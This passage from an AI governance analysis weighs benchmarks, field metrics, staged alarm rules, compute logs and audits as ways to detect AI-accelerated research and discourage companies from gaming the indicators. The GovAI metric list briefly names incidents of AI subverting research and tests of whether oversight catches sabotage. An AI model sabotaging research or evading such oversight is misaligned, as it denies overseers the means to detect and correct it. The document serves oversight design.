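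Response time determines whether even a benchmark is early enough. Suppose the trigger is a model that can do a certain research task half the time, and the company wants to be ready before models can do it 80% of the time. Going from 50% to 80% takes about two doublings of the time horizon. The company needs 140 days, two weeks for testing and eighteen for the response, so a benchmark gives enough warning as long as the doubling time is at least 70 days. If the doubling time is 105 days, the company has 70 days to spare. If it is 60 days, the company finishes about three weeks late, and to be ready in time it would have had to act on a forecast before the trigger was reached.

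A company that could respond in eight weeks instead of eighteen would need only 70 days in total, and the same benchmark would still give enough warning with a doubling time of 35 days. At the late-2026 pace, the company could also wait for a twelve-week investigation before acting. Preparing safeguards before any trigger goes off therefore lets a company rely less on forecasts and wait for stronger evidence.

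## Combining benchmarks and field measures

A threshold policy can also combine several indicators. Benchmarks give earlier warning, and field measures are harder to move by training a model, so a rule that uses both might get some of each advantage. The benefit depends on how the rule combines the two kinds of measure and whether they tend to be wrong at the same time.

### The GovAI metrics

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, proposed 14 metrics in four groups:

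| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks; the same performance compared with people and with human-AI teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; misalignment tests; compute efficiency |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; use of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
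| Organizational | Number and performance of researchers; distribution of compute; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

Six of these are mainly about whether people can still oversee the research, rather than how fast it is going. For acceleration, the most useful additions to benchmarks and surveys are probably the records of time, compute and spending.

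A company would measure how researchers spend their time by installing software that sorts what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues would take a large shift from doing research to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and an hour of checking may take more effort than an hour of coding. Time use can also change because the company has changed its priorities. Time records would be most useful alongside other data. For instance, Kwa's estimate of uplift at Anthropic is compatible with researchers spending 17% of their time on code or nearly all of it, and time records would show which.

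The compute metric divides a company's computing among training, experiments, its own staff's use of AI, and customer use. If staff use grows much faster than customer use, the company is probably automating more of its research rather than just growing. However, customer demand can also change the ratio, and companies may define the categories differently. An example published by OpenAI shows how much the categories matter. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the computing that its reinforcement-learning work devoted to those models fell by 59%. Increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall. By those figures, total reinforcement-learning computing fell by only about 2%, while a metric that covered only the newest models would have shown a much larger fall.

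Capital share is the simplest of the three to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending

The capital share of research spending should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do. But it also rises when a company does bigger training runs, pays more for chips or wastes compute. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose compute makes up 80% of a company's research spending, and in one year spending on compute quadruples while other spending doubles. The capital share rises to 89%, even if AI does no more of the research than before.

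Compute efficiency has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A company that only trained larger models could therefore measure a growing efficiency gain without finding any new methods.

Chan and colleagues also warn that most of their metrics lag, and that the relationship between automation and progress may be far from linear. Amdahl's law shows why. If AI did 90% of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be 100 times, though the automated share would have risen by only nine percentage points.

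They recommend that companies start with headcount, compute and capital share, which are fairly easy to compile, and add time records later. Compute data reveals a company's resources and productivity to its competitors, so they suggest governments collect it confidentially, along with data on capital share, subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Outside researchers can estimate compute and headcount from public sources, and could write the survey questions and time-tracking software for companies to use.

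### How CSET's list compares

Toner and colleagues sorted their indicators into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks of research tasks, and signs from inside companies. They also marked the ones that seemed especially easy to collect or especially valuable:

| Marked as | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Easy and valuable | Ability to complete long tasks; measurements of research progress, such as compute efficiency; researchers' impressions |
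| Valuable | Ability to do messy tasks; ability to learn new facts and skills on the job; size and sophistication of the tasks staff give to AI |
| Easy | Benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments; the gap between a company's internal and released models |
| Neither | Benchmarks for research ideas and for strategy; distribution of spending; hiring patterns; changes in what AI research involves |

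The indicators that the workshop marked as both useful and easy include a benchmark as well as field measures. Workshop members were less interested than Chan and colleagues in spending and headcount. They thought hiring patterns might change too slowly, because AI could sideline employees before the company hired or fired anyone. The GovAI metrics don't include the gap between internal and released models, but outsiders could use it to judge how far public benchmark results lag behind internal models.

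Neither list specifies a value that should trigger action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) criticizes the GovAI metrics for this and adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds for the metrics it publishes. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. OpenAI reports that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labor, but nobody had decided beforehand whether either company's figure would be a reason to act.

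### Requiring both signals, or either

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benchmark alarm goes off in 90% of quarters when AI research is accelerating and in 40% of quarters when it isn't. For a field alarm, the figures are 80% and 10%. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that one alarm being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong.

If a rule requires both alarms, it catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of quarters without acceleration. If either alarm is enough, the rule misses only the 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of accelerations that both alarms miss, so it catches 98%. However, it gives a false alarm in 46% of quarters without acceleration, since neither alarm goes off in the other 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

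The table adds two more invented assumptions. Acceleration is real in one quarter out of ten, and the benchmark result arrives one month after acceleration begins, while the field result arrives after nine months.

| Rule | Real accelerations caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark alone | 90% | 40% | 20% | 1 month |
| Field measure alone | 80% | 10% | 47% | 9 months |
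| Both required | 72% | 4% | 67% | 9 months |
| Either is enough | 98% | 46% | 19% | 1 month for 90%, 9 months for 8% |

An alarm that requires both the benchmark and the field measure to show an acceleration has none of the benchmark's lead time. It also misses more accelerations than the field measure alone, and its only advantage is fewer false alarms. An alarm that requires only one of the two keeps the lead time, but it is slightly weaker evidence of an acceleration than an alarm from the benchmark alone.

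False alarms also accumulate over a year. If quarters are independent, 87% of years without any acceleration would have at least one benchmark alarm, 34% would have at least one field alarm, and 15% would have both alarms for the same quarter. A company required to pause its research after every benchmark alarm would soon want to change the rule.

### When both are wrong together

The 4% depends on the errors being independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose that when the benchmark gives a false alarm, the field measure also gives one 20% of the time instead of 10%. Requiring both alarms then gives false alarms in 8% of quarters without acceleration, and the chance that a double alarm is right falls from 67% to 50%, which is hardly better than with the field measure alone. If every false field alarm coincides with a false benchmark alarm, the chance falls to 44%, which is worse than with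 the field measure alone.

The two measures can also miss the same accelerations. If the benchmark misses 10% of all accelerations, a rule that accepts either signal misses 2% of all accelerations when the field measure misses a fifth of those the benchmark misses, and 5% when it misses half of them.

In practice, indicators often share causes. The rise of reasoning models could explain why Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024, so the two results are weaker evidence of AI-driven research than two unrelated results would be. Different kinds of indicator can also share a cause. When a company buys more compute for research, as Tadepalli thinks Anthropic did, its staff run more experiments, its capital share rises and its models may improve faster, even if AI does none of the extra work. A rule that treated those three changes as separate confirmations would count the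 compute purchase three times.

### A staged rule

A staged rule uses the early signal for a decision that would do little harm if wrong, and the later signal for one that could do much more. When a benchmark triggers an alarm, outside evaluators get access to the company's records and the company must measure its research more closely. Whether restrictions follow then depends on the field evidence. This order makes sense because an alarm that is right 20% of the time justifies an action only if a false alarm does less than a quarter as much harm as acting too late. At 67%, the action is justified even if a false alarm does almost twice as much harm as acting too late.

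With the invented rates and independent errors, 10 of every 100 quarters would have real acceleration. The benchmark would trigger an inquiry in 45 quarters, and the field evidence would lead to restrictions in about 11 of those, of which about 7 would be justified. The benchmark would miss one real acceleration, so it makes sense to hold a few inquiries on a fixed schedule as well.

The staged rule has the same error rates as requiring both signals, but it can be faster. If the benchmark alarm comes after one month and the inquiry takes twelve weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, the decision comes after about four months instead of nine.

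The company can save more time by preparing while the inquiry is under way. Suppose its response takes 18 weeks to put in place. If it waits for the result, the response is ready 34 weeks after the acceleration begins (4 + 12 + 18). If it starts preparing at the benchmark alarm, the response is ready after 22 weeks. But about 34 of the 45 alarms would lead to no restrictions, and much of the preparation for those would be wasted.

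METR could do its work in twelve weeks because Anthropic already had scores for its models going back to March 2024, including the unreleased ones. At a company without such records, evaluators would have to wait for several new models before they could see a change of pace, and negotiating access could also take months. A staged rule therefore saves time only if companies keep the records and agree on access before any alarm.

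Using a benchmark to trigger an inquiry into field data sometimes only adds a step. If the benchmark is so easy that every new model triggers an inquiry, evaluators might as well monitor every company continuously. If companies already report good field data every quarter, the inquiry gives evaluators no new data. If acting late would be so harmful that a 20% chance of acceleration justifies restrictions, an inquiry just delays them.

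The rule also has to specify what happens when the inquiry is inconclusive. That could happen often, since even METR was unsure how to interpret much of its evidence from Anthropic. If unclear evidence means no restrictions, a company benefits from keeping the evidence unclear. Keeping restrictions in place until the evidence clears the company would give it a reason to open its records, but it would also be restricted after many false alarms. Mild restrictions that last only as long as the inquiry might be a tolerable compromise.

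*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could show that its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone. Because the milestone concerns safety rather than acceleration, the limits could apply without agreement on how much AI has sped up research.

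### What disagreement can reveal

When benchmark scores rise and field measures don't, the developer may have tuned its models to the tests. With the invented rates, a benchmark alarm without a field alarm is half as likely when acceleration is real as when it isn't (18% against 36%), so the estimated chance of acceleration falls from 10% to about 5%. This applies only once the field measure has had time to respond. If that takes nine months, the lack of a field alarm in the first eight isn't evidence either way.

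There are also innocent explanations. Staff may not have adopted the model yet, or may be waiting for compute or for a review of their work. The model may also need human help to do the tasks well. OpenAI found that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Alternatively, the company might be manipulating the field measure instead of the benchmark. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention.

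Testing the model on newly written tasks helps separate these causes. If its scores hold up, evaluators should look at how staff use the model and where their work gets stuck. A gap caused by slow adoption should shrink over the following months.

If instead field measures rise while benchmarks stay flat, the company may have tested its models half-heartedly to stay under a threshold. Other possible explanations are that the benchmark is saturated, that staff overestimate their productivity, or that the company has built a model mainly for research, as Anthropic may have done with Model 2.

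Two indicators can appear to conflict only because there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. When its staff reported a fourfold uplift, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that, or an uplift of about 40. Redwood Research puts the figure at around 5 and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies around 8. Suppose a survey finds an uplift of 4 and the capabilities index shows almost no acceleration. The two results are consistent under Anthropic's conversion, but Redwood Research's implies that progress should be about 1.75 times as fast, so at least one of the results would be wrong.

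Disagreement between two indicators is a useful check on gaming only if someone has written down in advance how far and how soon the second should move when the first does. Otherwise people will explain the disagreement away. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could both do this. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting slow progress could see a lasting limit, while those expecting fast progress could see a software problem that better tools would soon fix.

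### Letting a company choose its reading

The main objection to combining measures is that a company can emphasise whichever indicator suits it. Suppose a survey implies that progress is 1.2 times as fast as before, compute efficiency implies 1.8 and a capabilities index implies 2.4. A company that can choose the weights after seeing these results can report any figure from 1.2 to 2.4, but if equal weights were fixed in advance, it would have to report the average, 1.8.

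Fixed weights address that problem well, but they let developers know exactly which numbers to work on, and they become outdated as tests saturate. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher who said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". An outside body could revise the weights once a year and apply the changes only to later readings. Companies would know the current weights but couldn't change them after seeing their results.

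### Counting one benchmark several times

A mixture can also look more varied than it is. If n indicators are equally reliable and every pair has a correlation of ρ between their errors, they contain as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five programming benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Four of the five add almost nothing. Yet if a rule gave them and a staff survey equal weight, programming benchmarks would make up 83% of the result. The rule should average similar tests first and give weights to the groups.

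Pretraining loss would add different information because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. A developer that used reinforcement learning to tune a model to popular benchmarks wouldn't improve the model's loss. But loss would also miss real progress from reinforcement learning, which probably contributed a lot to the acceleration of 2024. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The combined measure could also include tests that evaluators keep private.

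Replacing tests regularly gives developers less reason to tune models to them, but new tasks can look like a change in the pace of AI progress, as they did when METR revised its suite in January 2026. Evaluators can deal with this by running both the old and new tests on a few generations of models before dropping the old ones.

### What a mixture would cost

METR's inquiry at Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" and expect a three-month trial of them to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of lab staff's time, not counting preparation. In each audit, researchers have to explain a piece of work to an outside auditor without using AI. If they can't, they must stop that work until they can. The trial would include 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one piece of work in ten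 would fail.

These costs are tiny for a company that spent nearly $10 billion on compute in a single quarter, as Anthropic did by You's estimate. Finding staff is harder. If evaluators checked five companies every quarter under the staged rule, the invented rates would lead to about nine inquiries a year. At METR's pace, those would take about five full-time specialists. Hiring that many is feasible, but AI companies want to hire the same people.

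### Reporting and audits

Confidential reporting would get sensitive evidence, including the kind that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, to a government that could act on it. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed information for the government and general information for the public. Former officials and others with government experience told them that companies already share a good deal informally. A strict legal duty could make companies more careful about what they share, because their lawyers would have more say.

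Another option in the GovAI proposal is to report totals for the whole industry, but these could hide a speedup at a single company. If one of five equal companies doubled its pace and the others didn't change, the average would rise to only 1.2 times the old pace. The government would still need each company's own figures. OpenAI goes further and says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

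Neither reporting nor fixed weights will help if the company's numbers are wrong, so someone has to audit them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, including how many chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen argue that a basic version wouldn't withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's compute and 20% during a slowdown. An error of 6% wouldn't hide a change that large, though it could hide a shift of a few points.

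Compute logs wouldn't show whether staff answered a survey honestly or were pressed to change their answers. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies pay outside organisations to run the surveys, using the same procedure at each company. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed would also monitor its published metrics, so they would at least have a chance to notice when a number changes because the company changed how it counts.
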